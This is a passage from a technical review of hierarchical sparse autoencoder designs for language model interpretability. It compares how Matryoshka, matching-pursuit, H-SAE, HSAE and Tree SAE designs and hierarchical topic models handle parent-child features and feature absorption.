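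Bussmann and colleagues had tried a similar change and rejected it. They weighted each loss by the number of latents that its dictionary added, and absorption got worse. With their usual five sizes, the smallest dictionary gets a seventeenth of the largest one's weight. The two results are compatible if a moderate reduction in the smaller dictionaries' weights removes some hedging and a large reduction brings absorption back.

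Chanin and colleagues also show that a single set of weights can't correct every latent. This makes sense because hedging grows with the child's frequency, which varies from concept to concept. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

Hedging doesn't seem to cancel out the benefit of nesting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared SAE designs on their artificial data, which make hedging almost unavoidable. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly, but their decoder vectors matched the true features best, and their latents were the best at detecting those features. These scores are averages over all the latents, so they don't show how well the parents did.

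*SAE++* (2026) objects that each larger dictionary has to reuse all the directions of the smaller ones, even where different directions would suit the finer level better. For a clean is-a relation the reuse is desirable, because every dog activation contains the animal direction. Instability is a more serious problem for recovering a hierarchy. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting doesn't guarantee that the same latents reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity. If the parents change from run to run, it's hard to attribute the hierarchy to the language model.

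### Different penalties for different groups

Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, change the sparsity penalty instead of the reconstruction error. They divide the latents into five groups and halve the penalty from each group to the next, so the last group's penalty is a sixteenth of the first's. If the penalty is L1, the two-latent model shows why this could help. When the parent's penalty is a fraction $r$ of the child's, the exact reconstruction with the lowest total penalty has $\delta = r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, up to a maximum of 1. With equal penalties, $\delta$ is 1 and absorption is complete. It falls to 0.58 if the animal latent is one group after the dog latent, and to 0.06 if it is four groups after. But nothing in this calculation ensures that the animal latent has the lower penalty, and if it has the higher one,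 absorption is complete again. Li and Ren report less absorption, and they interpret negative correlations between the groups as confirmation of a hierarchy. If these are correlations between activations, that interpretation is doubtful, because a parent should fire whenever its child does.

### Matching pursuit

The other design described in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), changes how the SAE selects latents. It replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. The algorithm starts with the activation as the residual, the part still to be explained, and repeats three steps:

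1. Find the decoder vector $d_j$, of length 1, that has the largest dot product with the residual $r$.
2. Add that dot product to the latent's activation $z_j$.
3. Subtract $(d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$ from the residual.

Matching pursuit stops after a set number of rounds. After each round, the residual is at right angles to the vector just subtracted. This suits the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, because removing the animal part of a dog activation leaves the part specific to dogs. The error also never rises from one round to the next (*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025), so users can allow more latents after training without making the reconstruction worse.

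Suppose the animal latent has the vector $(1, 0)$ and the dog latent has the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$, which already contains some of the animal direction. The input is a dog token, $(1, 1)$.

| Round | Residual before | Dot product with animal | Dot product with dog | Latent chosen | Residual after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.40 | Dog | (0.16, −0.12) |
| 2 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.16 | 0.00 | Animal | (0, −0.12) |

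An encoder that used both first-round dot products would reconstruct the token as $(1.84, 1.12)$, counting the animal part almost twice. Matching pursuit avoids this and gets close to the right answer, but it chooses the latent that fits best, which isn't necessarily the most general one. Here it picks the dog latent first, and the animal latent then fires at only 0.16, which is soft absorption. If the dog latent pointed exactly along $(1,1)$, the animal latent wouldn't fire at all. With a clean refinement latent, $(0,1)$, both would fire at 1. The algorithm therefore keeps the parent active only if training has already produced a clean dictionary.

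On the artificial tree with 11 top-level concepts, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents but preserved the similarities between siblings, while the Matryoshka SAE kept the parents but not the similarities. Only the MP-SAE recovered both. When the researchers made the siblings more similar, the MP-SAE still recovered both at low and moderate similarity, but not at high similarity. On four image and image-text models, it also explained more of the variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity.

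Cao and colleagues got the opposite result for absorption on a language model. They trained SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small and ran the first-letter tests. The MP-SAEs did significantly worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on both absorption and splitting. The MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than any other design tested, but their latents were more similar to one another and harder to interpret.

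Several differences between the experiments could explain this, including competition for rounds, the same pressure that causes absorption in a BatchTopK SAE. A language model's activation contains many concepts at once, so representing a dog in one round instead of two frees a round for another concept. The artificial tree has only 20 concepts, and few of them occur together, so saving a round probably helps little.

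The subtraction step also makes similar latents exclude each other. In the worked example, choosing the dog latent cut the animal latent's dot product from 1.00 to 0.16, so in a crowded activation some other latent would probably be chosen next. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports evidence of this in image models. The MP-SAE dictionaries had more overlap between latents than those of other SAEs, but the latents that fired together on an input overlapped less. This helps reconstruction, but it means that a parent rarely fires with a child that has absorbed part of its direction.

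The success on the small tree probably depends on how uncrowded that data is. The most direct evidence comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, which are much more crowded. Each direction overlaps slightly with many others, so subtracting one leaves fragments that don't belong to any concept in the input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that MP-SAEs used later rounds of matching pursuit to fit these fragments, improving their reconstructions without learning the true features. Choosing latents greedily may also be brittle under extreme noise, according to the paper that introduced the MP-SAE, which presents the design as a way to study hierarchical representations and not as a better SAE in general.

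## Does building a tree into the autoencoder produce real parents and children?

Three newer designs build parent-child links into the autoencoder, whereas with a Matryoshka SAE researchers have to work them out afterwards. Two of them, H-SAE and Tree SAE, let a child latent fire only when its parent fires. This makes activation coverage perfect, but the parent can still fire faintly, miss instances or have an unrelated meaning. The third, HSAE (a different design from H-SAE), only encourages parents and children to fire together. On Gemma-2-2B, its parents fire on about three quarters of the inputs on which their children fire.

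### Tree-structured sparse coding

The rule that a child needs its parent is older than SAEs. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010) applied it to sparse coding, which searches for the best activations for each input instead of using an encoder. The learned vectors are arranged in a tree, and a vector can be active only if all the vectors above it are active, so "dog" requires "animal".

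The rule comes from a change to the sparsity penalty. An ordinary count charges one unit for each active vector. The tree version charges one unit for each vector that is active or has an active descendant:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_j \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \text{ or any of its descendants is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If "dog" is active, the charge for "animal" applies whether or not "animal" is active too, so leaving it off saves nothing. This count is hard to optimise, so Jenatton and colleagues used a smoother substitute. They group each vector with its descendants, take the largest activation in each group, and add these up. In the two-latent model of absorption, with decoder vectors of length 1, the penalties on a dog token are:

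| Penalty | Animal and dog both fire, no absorption | Dog has fully absorbed animal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Tree count | 2 | 2 |
| Tree penalty with largest activations | 2.00 | 2.83 |

The two ordinary penalties favour absorption. The tree count is neutral, and its substitute favours the clean solution over every degree of absorption. That last result depends on measuring each group by its largest activation. Jenatton and colleagues also tried a version that uses each group's Euclidean length instead, and in the same model its penalty is lowest at a $\delta$ of about 0.3, which is mild soft absorption.

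This protection only works if "dog" sits below "animal" in the tree. Jenatton and colleagues choose the shape of the tree in advance, and training determines which vector goes in each position. For images, they tried 21 shapes and kept the one that worked best on validation data. The rule can also break when activations must be non-negative, as in most SAEs, because this requirement can set a parent to zero while its child stays active.

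The tree helped most when more of the data was missing. Jenatton and colleagues removed pixels from small image patches and used the learned vectors to fill them in. With 90% of the pixels missing, the error was 65.9 with the tree and 72.1 without it. With half missing, the errors were 18.6 and 19.3. But better reconstruction doesn't require is-a relations. In the image dictionary, coarse patterns tended to be near the root and fine detail near the leaves. When Jenatton and colleagues applied the method to 1,714 machine-learning papers, the root collected very common words with little meaning, and narrower subjects such as neuroscience sat below it. Almost every paper uses the common words, so the root covers the neuroscience topic very well, but it isn't a broader category that includes neuroscience.

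### A small dictionary inside each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, brought the rule to SAEs. Their H-SAE starts as an ordinary TopK SAE and attaches a small dictionary to each latent. When the animal latent fires, it opens its own dictionary, which might contain sublatents for dogs and cats. If the animal latent is silent, its dictionary stays closed. The reconstruction is

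$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(P_j x) \Big).$$

The first term is the usual contribution of latent $j$. In the second, the matrix $P_j$ reduces the activation to four or eight dimensions, a small SAE selects one of 16 or 64 sublatents, and $U_j$ maps the result back to full size. This follows the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, in which "dog" is "animal" plus a refinement. (Kiho Park is also an author of the H-SAE paper.) In the running example, the animal latent contributes $(1,0,0)$ and its dog sublatent adds $(0,1,0)$.

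No separate step assigns parents. Each sublatent belongs to one top-level latent from the start, and training determines what both of them represent. The main part of the loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{top}} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{\text{top}}$ uses only the top-level latents. Without the second term, a top-level latent could serve merely as a switch for its dictionary. There are also two small penalties, one on the activations and one that discourages top-level latents from duplicating each other. Muchane and colleagues removed these penalties in a smaller experiment and saw no obvious change in the hierarchy, though they judged this only by looking at examples.

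This design removes one reason for absorption. In an ordinary TopK SAE, representing a dog token with an animal latent and a dog latent takes two of the $k$ places. In an H-SAE it takes one, because only the parent counts towards $k$. But an H-SAE can still learn a separate top-level dog latent whose decoder vector includes the animal direction, and that also takes one place. The 0.1 term even slightly favours this latent, since it leaves no error on a dog token, while the animal latent alone leaves an error of 1. The main reason to learn a shared animal latent instead is that the number of top-level latents is limited.

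Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed activations much better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of top-level latents, and one H-SAE matched an ordinary SAE that needed four times as much computation. Part of this gain comes from using more latents, because both designs used 32 top-level latents per activation but the H-SAE could add 32 sublatents. In the first-letter test, the H-SAEs showed less absorption than the ordinary SAEs, and their absorption grew more slowly with width.

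The H-SAEs also had fewer latents that duplicated each other across languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 H-SAE latents appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. The other language pairs showed similar differences. Having fewer duplicates helps anyone reading the latents, but this comparison doesn't test the links between parents and children.

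The evidence for those links consists of examples, and they are mixed. One top-level latent fires on question words and has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who", which is a proper is-a relation. In other examples, the parent is a subject and the sublatent is something that comes up within it, not a kind of it. A latent for marriage has a sublatent for divorce, one for the San Francisco Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford, and one for airports has a sublatent for airport size.

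A link can also be correct while the latents fire on the wrong inputs. When Muchane and colleagues trained an H-SAE on Gemma's unembedding vectors, the word "Chicago" activated a latent for US states and its sublatent for Midwestern states. The link is correct because Midwestern states are US states, but both latents fired on a city.

Each small dictionary also selects a sublatent even when none fits. In one of these smaller runs, "Queen" activated a top-level latent for "king" at 0.53, while the selected sublatent, for crowns, had an activation of about −0.001 (the design lets small negative values through). Determining whether a child is really present therefore requires an activation threshold.

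*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adapts the H-SAE to image models trained with labelled concepts. It points out that attaching further dictionaries to the sublatents could give any number of levels, but it stops at two discovered levels. On artificial kitchen scenes, its detectors scored 0.80 for ingredients such as apples and 0.79 for variants such as red apples, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

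### What a gate guarantees

The rule that a child can fire only when its parent does acts as a gate on the child. It makes activation coverage equal to 1 for every linked pair, whatever the latents represent. Suppose the animal latent misses 50 of the 200 dog tokens:

| | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dog tokens on which the animal latent fires | 150 | 150 |
| Dog tokens on which the dog latent fires | 200 | 150 |
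| Activation coverage | 0.75 | 1 |
| Dog tokens that the dog latent misses | 0 | 50 |

The gate makes the dog latent miss the same tokens as the animal latent, which removes those tokens from the coverage calculation without repairing the animal latent. An operator who watches for dogs now misses more of them, with no improvement in detecting animals. Coverage would be perfect even if the dog latent were placed under a vehicle latent, since the dog latent would then fire only on tokens that also activate the vehicle latent. Training would probably discourage this arrangement because it reconstructs most dog tokens badly.

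Coverage is evidence of a hierarchy only when it could have been lower. For a gated design, one could calculate coverage from the child's activation before the gate, or count how many labelled dog tokens the dog latent activates on.

The gate removes the training incentive for full absorption between a linked parent and child. Without a gate, full absorption causes no reconstruction error in the two-latent model. With a gate, the inactive animal latent also turns off the dog latent, so nothing represents the token and the squared error rises from 0 to 2.

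Soft absorption can survive because the gate opens whenever the parent's activation is above zero. At $\delta = 0.9$, the animal latent's activation of 0.1 on a dog token is enough to open it. The main obstacle to soft absorption is the TopK step, which may drop a parent this weak in favour of other latents. Grandien and colleagues, whose independent test on images includes the H-SAE, also ask that a parent usually fire at least as strongly as its child and that their strengths rise together, but the gate enforces neither condition.

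A gate has no effect on latents that the tree doesn't link. If "animal" and "dog" are both top-level latents, "dog" can absorb "animal" just as in an ordinary SAE.

### Parents as the sum of their children

The HSAE in *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) consists of four SAEs trained together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. It has no gate, and each SAE reconstructs the whole activation by itself. The tree links latents in each SAE to parent latents in the next smaller one, so an animal latent in the first SAE might have a dog latent in the second as its child.

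Besides the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms for each SAE, the loss includes a term for each parent $p$ that has children:

$$0.01\,\Big\lVert z_p d_p - \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{children of } p} z_c d_c \Big\rVert_2^2$$

This term is small when the parent's output is close to the sum of its children's outputs. Suppose the dog latent contributes the full dog vector, $(1,1,0)$, on a dog token. The squared difference is 1 if the animal latent contributes $(1,0,0)$ and 2 if it does not fire, so the term encourages the parent to fire with its child.

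The term also pulls the latents away from the is-a geometry. When only one child fires, the difference can reach zero only if the parent and child have the same direction, which would make "dog" the same as "animal". If there is no horse latent, the animal latent fires on a horse token without any child, and the term penalises that too. The penalty is lowest when the children cover all of the parent's instances, which an is-a relation does not require. With a weight of 0.01, these pressures are weak compared with the reconstruction error.

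The random swaps work towards the same goal. When Luo and colleagues calculate an SAE's reconstruction during training, they sometimes replace a latent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions. The reconstruction then works only if the two are roughly interchangeable. They give the swap rate as 5%. (The printed formula would keep the parent 5% of the time and swap it otherwise, but this is probably a slip, since the paper warns that high rates make training unstable.)

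Every 5,000 training steps, the method reassigns each latent's parent to the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder vector. The fifth of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. Matching by decoder vectors or by how often two latents fire together gave nearly the same results. The sizes of the SAEs limit the tree. About 3,300 latents in the second SAE have a parent among the 2,048 in the first, an average of 1.6 children for each latent in the first, so a broad concept such as "animal" can have many children only if others have few or none.

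Luo and colleagues compared the HSAE with four separately trained SAEs, whose latents they linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of about 50, they found:

| | HSAE | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the parent fires when its child does | 0.769 | 0.662 |
| Chance that a child fires when its parent does | 0.432 | 0.343 |
| Mismatches between parents and children (lower is better) | 21.3 | 36.1 |
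| Absorption score, 2,048 latents (higher is better) | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| Absorption score, 16,384 latents (higher is better) | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| Variance explained, 16,384 latents | 71.0% | 71.2% |

The first row is activation coverage, which is informative here because no gate forces it to be 1. If the animal and dog latents were a typical pair, the animal latent would miss about 46 of the 200 dog tokens on which the dog latent fires. With separate SAEs, it would miss about 68, so most of the coverage is present without training for a hierarchy. On another language model, Qwen3-4B, coverage was only 0.347 for the HSAE and 0.309 for the separate SAEs, which means a typical parent fails to fire on about two thirds of the inputs that activate its child.

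The mismatch measure predicts that a parent fires whenever at least one of its children does, and counts how often this is wrong. It provided most of the evidence about which parts of the design matter:

| Version | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Full HSAE | 21.3 |
| No random swaps | about 22.2 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| Every latent must have a parent | 24.0 |
| Tree fixed early in training | 24.2 |
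| No parent-child loss | 29.7 |
| Separate SAEs | 36.1 |

The parent-child loss contributes most, and the swaps add little. But the loss directly trains parents to match their children, so a better match doesn't show that the links are is-a relations.

Luo and colleagues report one minus the usual SAEBench absorption score. Converted back, their results show that the HSAE halved absorption from 0.156 to 0.078 at 16,384 latents. At 2,048 latents there was little absorption to remove, and the HSAE was slightly worse. The test measures absorption within a single SAE, while the tree only links latents in different SAEs. So although the improvement is real, it doesn't show that linked parents and children avoid absorption.

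Luo and colleagues checked the meaning of the links by giving a language model 15 example texts for each latent in a pair and asking whether one concept was a subset or a more specific version of the other. Across 5,000 pairs, the HSAE's links passed more often than those between separate SAEs. But the prompt doesn't specify which latent should be the parent, so a link that put "animal" under "dog" would pass as easily as one that put "dog" under "animal". Most of the examples are also texts on which the latents fire most strongly, so the test provides little evidence about their weaker firings.

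The paper's examples include both is-a relations and looser ones. A latent for time has one child for days and another for longer periods. The days latent has a child for parts of the day, such as morning and afternoon, which are not kinds of day. A latent for science, technology and research has a child for scientific disciplines. The disciplines latent has one child that fires on names such as "biology", but another that fires on the word "science" itself. Luo and colleagues caution that such labels simplify what the latents fire on.

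### A gated tree that changes during training

The Tree SAE from Cao and colleagues combines a gate with a tree that can change. It divides a single dictionary into layers, and each latent has a parent in an earlier layer or sits directly under an imaginary root that is always on. A latent with a real parent fires only if that parent fires:

$$z_c^* = \begin{cases} z_c & \text{if } z_p^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

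The loss adds up reconstruction errors layer by layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE, so the gate is the main addition. Cao and colleagues also use an auxiliary loss to revive latents that have stopped firing.

Gates make dead latents more likely, because a child under a parent that rarely fires is rarely trained. Cao and colleagues therefore move dead latents to other parents during training. For each possible parent, they add up the reconstruction error on the inputs where that parent fires. They distribute the children so that the smallest amount of error per child is as large as possible. For example, if the animal latent has a total error of 600 and the vehicle latent has 300, "animal" would get two of three children and "vehicle" would get one, which gives an error of 300 per child.

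Only latents that haven't fired for more than 10 million tokens move, and each takes the first open position. That position doesn't depend on what the latent previously represented, so a child starts learning about its parent's inputs only after it is placed there. Halfway through training, the remaining dead latents move to the root, where they can fire freely. These latents are only formally part of the tree, since they have no real parent.

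The earlier example of a "time" latent that covers a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" comes from one of these Tree SAEs, so the design doesn't remove such false parents. Cao and colleagues therefore added a reconstruction condition, which requires both latents to help represent the child concept. With $u$ as the direction of a probe for the child latent's firings, the score is

$$S = \min(u \cdot d_c,\; u \cdot d_p),$$

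where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder vectors of the child and parent.

They also offer a proof that the layered loss, together with the gate, favours parents that meet this condition. The proof considers one parent and one child on tokens about a single concept. If that concept is "dog", and a dog token's activation has length 1, the lowest possible losses in three cases are:

| Direction of the parent's decoder vector | Ordinary loss | Layered loss |
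|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to dogs | 0 | 1 |
| Animal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss doesn't distinguish these cases. The layered loss rules out an unrelated parent, but it is lowest when the parent represents "dog" itself. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this second outcome. In practice, the parent also has to represent cats and horses, which pulls its vector back towards "animal". How far the vector moves depends on how common each animal is, so this is the same compromise that causes hedging in a Matryoshka SAE.

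Passing both tests doesn't establish an is-a relation or rule out soft absorption. The two-latent model at $\delta = 0.9$ passes both. Its coverage is 1, and the dot product with the dog direction is about 0.71 for the animal latent and almost 1 for the dog latent. A leash latent could also pass as a child of "dog" if the dog latent fired whenever a text mentioned a leash and the model's activations for "leash" contained enough of the dog direction.

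Cao and colleagues tested Tree SAEs in the same GPT-2 small experiment as the matching-pursuit SAEs, at an L0 between 32 and 80. On absorption and splitting, the Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs and clearly better than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed activations better than both, so the gate didn't reduce accuracy overall. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which suggests they learned different parts of the parent's range.

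To test the links, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the most frequently firing half of the latents. A pair counted as hierarchical if the decoder vectors of both parent and child were among the five in the dictionary that best matched the child's probe direction. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other designs. The tree's links were also slightly more reliable than pairs chosen by how often latents fired together.

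The gate may help a Tree SAE pass this test. It lets the child fire only on inputs where the parent also fires, so a probe trained to detect the child's firings is likely to pick up some of the parent's direction. The time latent is an exception, since a very faint parent leaves little for the probe to detect.

Most of the activity was also near the root. In a Tree SAE with two layers and an L0 of 32, the second layer held three quarters of the dictionary, but only 6 of its latents fired on each token, compared with about 26 in the first layer. Most active parents therefore had no active child.

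Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some links in the tree still fail the reconstruction condition and that Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other designs. In one experiment, moving dead latents left almost none dead, while 8% of one layer stayed dead without the moves. But that experiment applied the auxiliary loss to every layer, while the main runs applied it only to the first layer because that gave better reconstructions. They suggest that a softer gate might work better than further changes to how they assign parents.

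### What each design means by "parent"

In an H-SAE, a parent is the latent that activates a small dictionary. In an HSAE, it is a coarser substitute for its children. In a Tree SAE, it is a latent that must fire for its children to fire and that helps reconstruct the input without them.

| | H-SAE | HSAE | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a latent gets its parent | Fixed from the start | Most similar encoder vector, updated regularly | Remaining error, for dead latents only |
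| How it represents a dog | Animal plus a refinement | Animal in one SAE, dog in the next | Animal plus whatever is missing |
| Can "dog" fire without "animal"? | No | Yes | No |
| Levels tested | 2 | 4 | 2 and 4 |

These differences affect what happens when someone switches off the animal latent. In an H-SAE or a Tree SAE, this also switches off the dog latents below it, so one change removes most of the category, though it misses any dog latent elsewhere in the tree. In an HSAE, the dog latent belongs to a different SAE and carries its own copy of the animal direction, so switching off the parent doesn't affect it. The user has to follow the links and switch off each child as well.

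All three designs allow a latent at most one parent, but a dog is both a canine and a domestic animal. An HSAE would omit one of these links. In a gated design, the choice of parent also affects when the child can fire. A dog latent under "domestic animal" would not fire in a passage about strays if the domestic-animal latent didn't fire there, even though the canine latent might have fired on every dog.

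## How do hierarchical topic models learn a tree, and what do they assume?

Hierarchical topic models learn a tree of topics from word counts by searching for one that explains which words appear together in documents. The best-known model, hierarchical LDA, assumes that each document follows a single path from the root of the tree to a leaf. Any document that can draw words from a dog topic can therefore also draw them from the animal topic above it, which removes most of the pressure towards absorption. But the trees depend heavily on the settings, and their levels show how widely words are used, which is often unrelated to is-a relations.

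### Topics without a tree

Most hierarchical topic models extend latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a flat model introduced by Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. LDA describes an imaginary process that could have produced the documents:

1. Choose the document's topic proportions $\theta_d$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of proportions that add up to 1.
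2. For each word, choose a topic according to these proportions.
3. Choose the word from that topic's distribution over the vocabulary.

Fitting the model means working backwards from the words to the topics and proportions. If $\phi_{tw}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $t$, the probability of $w$ in document $d$ is

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_t \theta_{dt}\,\phi_{tw}.$$

Suppose an article draws 50% of its words from a dog topic, 30% from a cat topic and 20% from a cooking topic. If "fur" has a probability of 0.02 in the dog topic, 0.03 in the cat topic and 0 in the cooking topic, its probability in the article is 0.019. The article's word probabilities are a weighted sum of the topics, so a topic plays much the same role as a decoder vector.

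LDA ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same document. The user also has to choose the number of topics in advance. Blei, Ng and Jordan say in a footnote that they make no claims about topics beyond their usefulness for representing distributions over words.

LDA doesn't relate topics to one another, so every topic needs its own copy of the general words. Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007), in *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies*, fitted LDA with 50 topics to 536 abstracts from a computer science journal. In all ten of the topics they chose at random to print, "the" was among the five most probable words. This resembles absorption, because each specific topic includes general words that could have had a topic of their own. People usually delete words like "the" before fitting LDA, but they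 can't delete general words about animals if they want an animal topic.

### The nested Chinese restaurant process

A hierarchical model needs a rule for how likely each possible tree is before it has seen any words. Blei, Griffiths and Jordan used the nested Chinese restaurant process, named after a story about customers choosing tables. Documents arrive one at a time, and each new document joins an existing branch with a probability proportional to the number of documents already there, or opens a new branch. With $n$ documents already placed, $n_i$ of them in branch $i$, the probabilities are

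$$p(\text{branch } i) = \frac{n_i}{n + \gamma}, \qquad p(\text{new branch}) = \frac{\gamma}{n + \gamma}.$$

The concentration $\gamma$ controls how often new branches open. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the branches about animals, vehicles and food hold six, three and one documents. The next document joins these branches with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and opens a new one with probability 1/11.

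"Nested" means that the process then makes the same kind of choice for the document one level down. If four of the six animal documents are in a dog branch and two are in a cat branch, a document that has joined the animal branch goes on to dogs with probability 4/7, to cats with probability 2/7 and to a new branch with probability 1/7. The path from the root through animals to dogs has probability 6/11 × 4/7, or about 0.31. The branch labels are just for the reader, since the process uses only the counts.

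The rule favours large branches but always allows new ones, so nobody has to fix the number of branches beforehand. The order in which documents arrive doesn't change the probability of the final arrangement, so when fitting the model, one can remove any document from the tree and treat it as the latest arrival.

### Hierarchical LDA

In hierarchical LDA (hLDA), every node of the tree is a topic. The imaginary process for a document is:

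1. Choose a path from the root to a leaf with the nested Chinese restaurant process.
2. Choose what proportion of the document's words comes from each level of the path.
3. For each word, choose a level according to these proportions, then choose the word from the topic at that level.

An article about dogs might draw "the" from the root, "fur" from the animal topic and "leash" from the dog topic. It can't use the cat topic or anything under vehicles.

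These steps don't specify that "animal" is more general than "dog". Blei and colleagues explain that general topics end up near the root because more documents share the topics there. Every document's path includes the root, so the root topic fits best if it contains words that all documents use. Only documents whose paths pass through the animal topic use it, and fewer use the dog topic. It also helped that Blei and colleagues gave the upper topics a prior that favours spreading probability over many words, and made documents likely to draw more words from the upper levels.

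A parent topic in hLDA contains the vocabulary that the documents below it share, and each child contains what is left over, so the parent isn't a summary of its children. This resembles the clean solution for an SAE, in which an animal latent supplies the direction all animals share and a dog latent supplies only what distinguishes dogs from other animals.

### Fitting the tree

Computing the best tree exactly is infeasible, so Blei and colleagues used Gibbs sampling, which starts from some arrangement and repeatedly redraws one piece of it while holding the rest fixed. In each sweep, the sampler takes each document out of the tree in turn and draws a new path for it, weighting each possible path by its probability under the restaurant process and by how well its topics fit the document's words.

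The sampler then redraws the level of each word. In the version used by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Inference for Nested Chinese Restaurant Process Topic Models*, the probability of level $l$ for word $w$ in document $d$ is proportional to

$$(n_{dl} + \alpha)\,\frac{n_{lw} + \eta}{n_l + V\eta}.$$

Here $n_{dl}$ is the number of the document's other words on that level, $n_{lw}$ is how often the topic at that level currently has the word, $n_l$ is the total number of words in the topic, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The constants $\alpha$ and $\eta$ keep the probabilities above zero. Suppose the word is "fur", the document is about dogs, and the constants are small enough to ignore:

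| Level | Document's other words there | "fur" in the topic | All words in the topic | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 50 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Animals | 30 | 40 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 75% |
| Dogs | 20 | 5 | 500 | 0.2 | 25% |

"Fur" will probably go to the animal topic, because that topic already has many copies of it. After thousands of sweeps, the sampler mostly visits trees that explain the documents well. For the computer science abstracts, Blei and colleagues ran 10,000 sweeps and discarded the first 2,000. They show the most probable trees the sampler visited.

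hLDA can recover the true tree when its assumptions hold. Blei and colleagues generated ten artificial collections from the model itself, each with 100 documents of 250 words and a three-level tree. The sampler recovered eight of the ten trees exactly. For one of the other two, it put a single document on the wrong path. For the other, a wrong tree was more probable than the true one, given so few documents. The artificial topics shared few words, and Blei and colleagues expect real collections with ambiguous words and similar topics to be harder.

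On the 536 computer science abstracts, hLDA produced 25 topics. The root collected words such as "the" and "of". The level below separated areas such as databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking, and the third level divided these further.

### Does anything like absorption remain?

In hLDA, a document can reach the dog topic only through the animal topic, so the parent is available whenever the child is. A flat SAE has no such rule, so its dog latent can fire without its animal latent. The gates in an H-SAE or a Tree SAE impose a similar rule on latents. hLDA assumes that documents were generated this way, and the rule holds for the true topics only if that assumption is right.

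But a document doesn't have to use every topic available to it. Suppose each dog document draws 60% of its words from the animal topic and 40% from the dog topic. If the dog topic instead mixed the two sets of words in those proportions, the dog documents could draw all their words from it, and every word would have the same probability as before. The fit to the words can't distinguish these two solutions, just as reconstruction error can't detect absorption in the two-latent SAE.

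Other parts of hLDA favour the shared topic. Documents differ in how many general words they contain, and separate animal and dog topics can fit this variation better than a fixed mixture of the two. A small $\eta$ also makes a word unlikely to enter a topic that doesn't already contain it. In a given tree, it is therefore more probable for "fur" to appear once in the animal topic than separately in the dog and cat topics. This preference for sparse topics discourages absorption, whereas sparsity in an SAE encourages it.

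Copies can still occur despite this pressure. In the table above, "fur" has a 25% chance of joining the dog topic because five earlier copies are already there. Without them, the chance would be almost zero. A sampler that puts some general words in a leaf early on can therefore keep adding more copies of them. Blei and colleagues report that the most probable words of a parent topic in their computer science tree differ from those of its children, which suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale. However, they show only five words per topic, so less prominent copies wouldn't appear in the figure.

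Duplication does occur between branches, because each document has only one path through the tree. *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Paisley, Wang and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an article about an injured athlete, which contains both sports words and medical words. Neither subject includes the other, so the tree must repeat medical words somewhere under sports, or sports words under medicine. Someone looking for every medical document would have to check several medical topics in different parts of the tree, so this duplication is more like feature splitting than absorption.

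### More than one path

Paisley and colleagues removed the single-path assumption with the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process. All documents share one tree, but each document has its own probabilities for the branches, and each word follows its own path from the root. At every node, the word either stops and comes from that node's topic or moves on to a child. In the vet example, some words could stop in the dog topic and others in a medical topic, so the tree needs only one copy of each topic. A word that reaches the dog topic has first passed through the animal topic, where it could have stopped.

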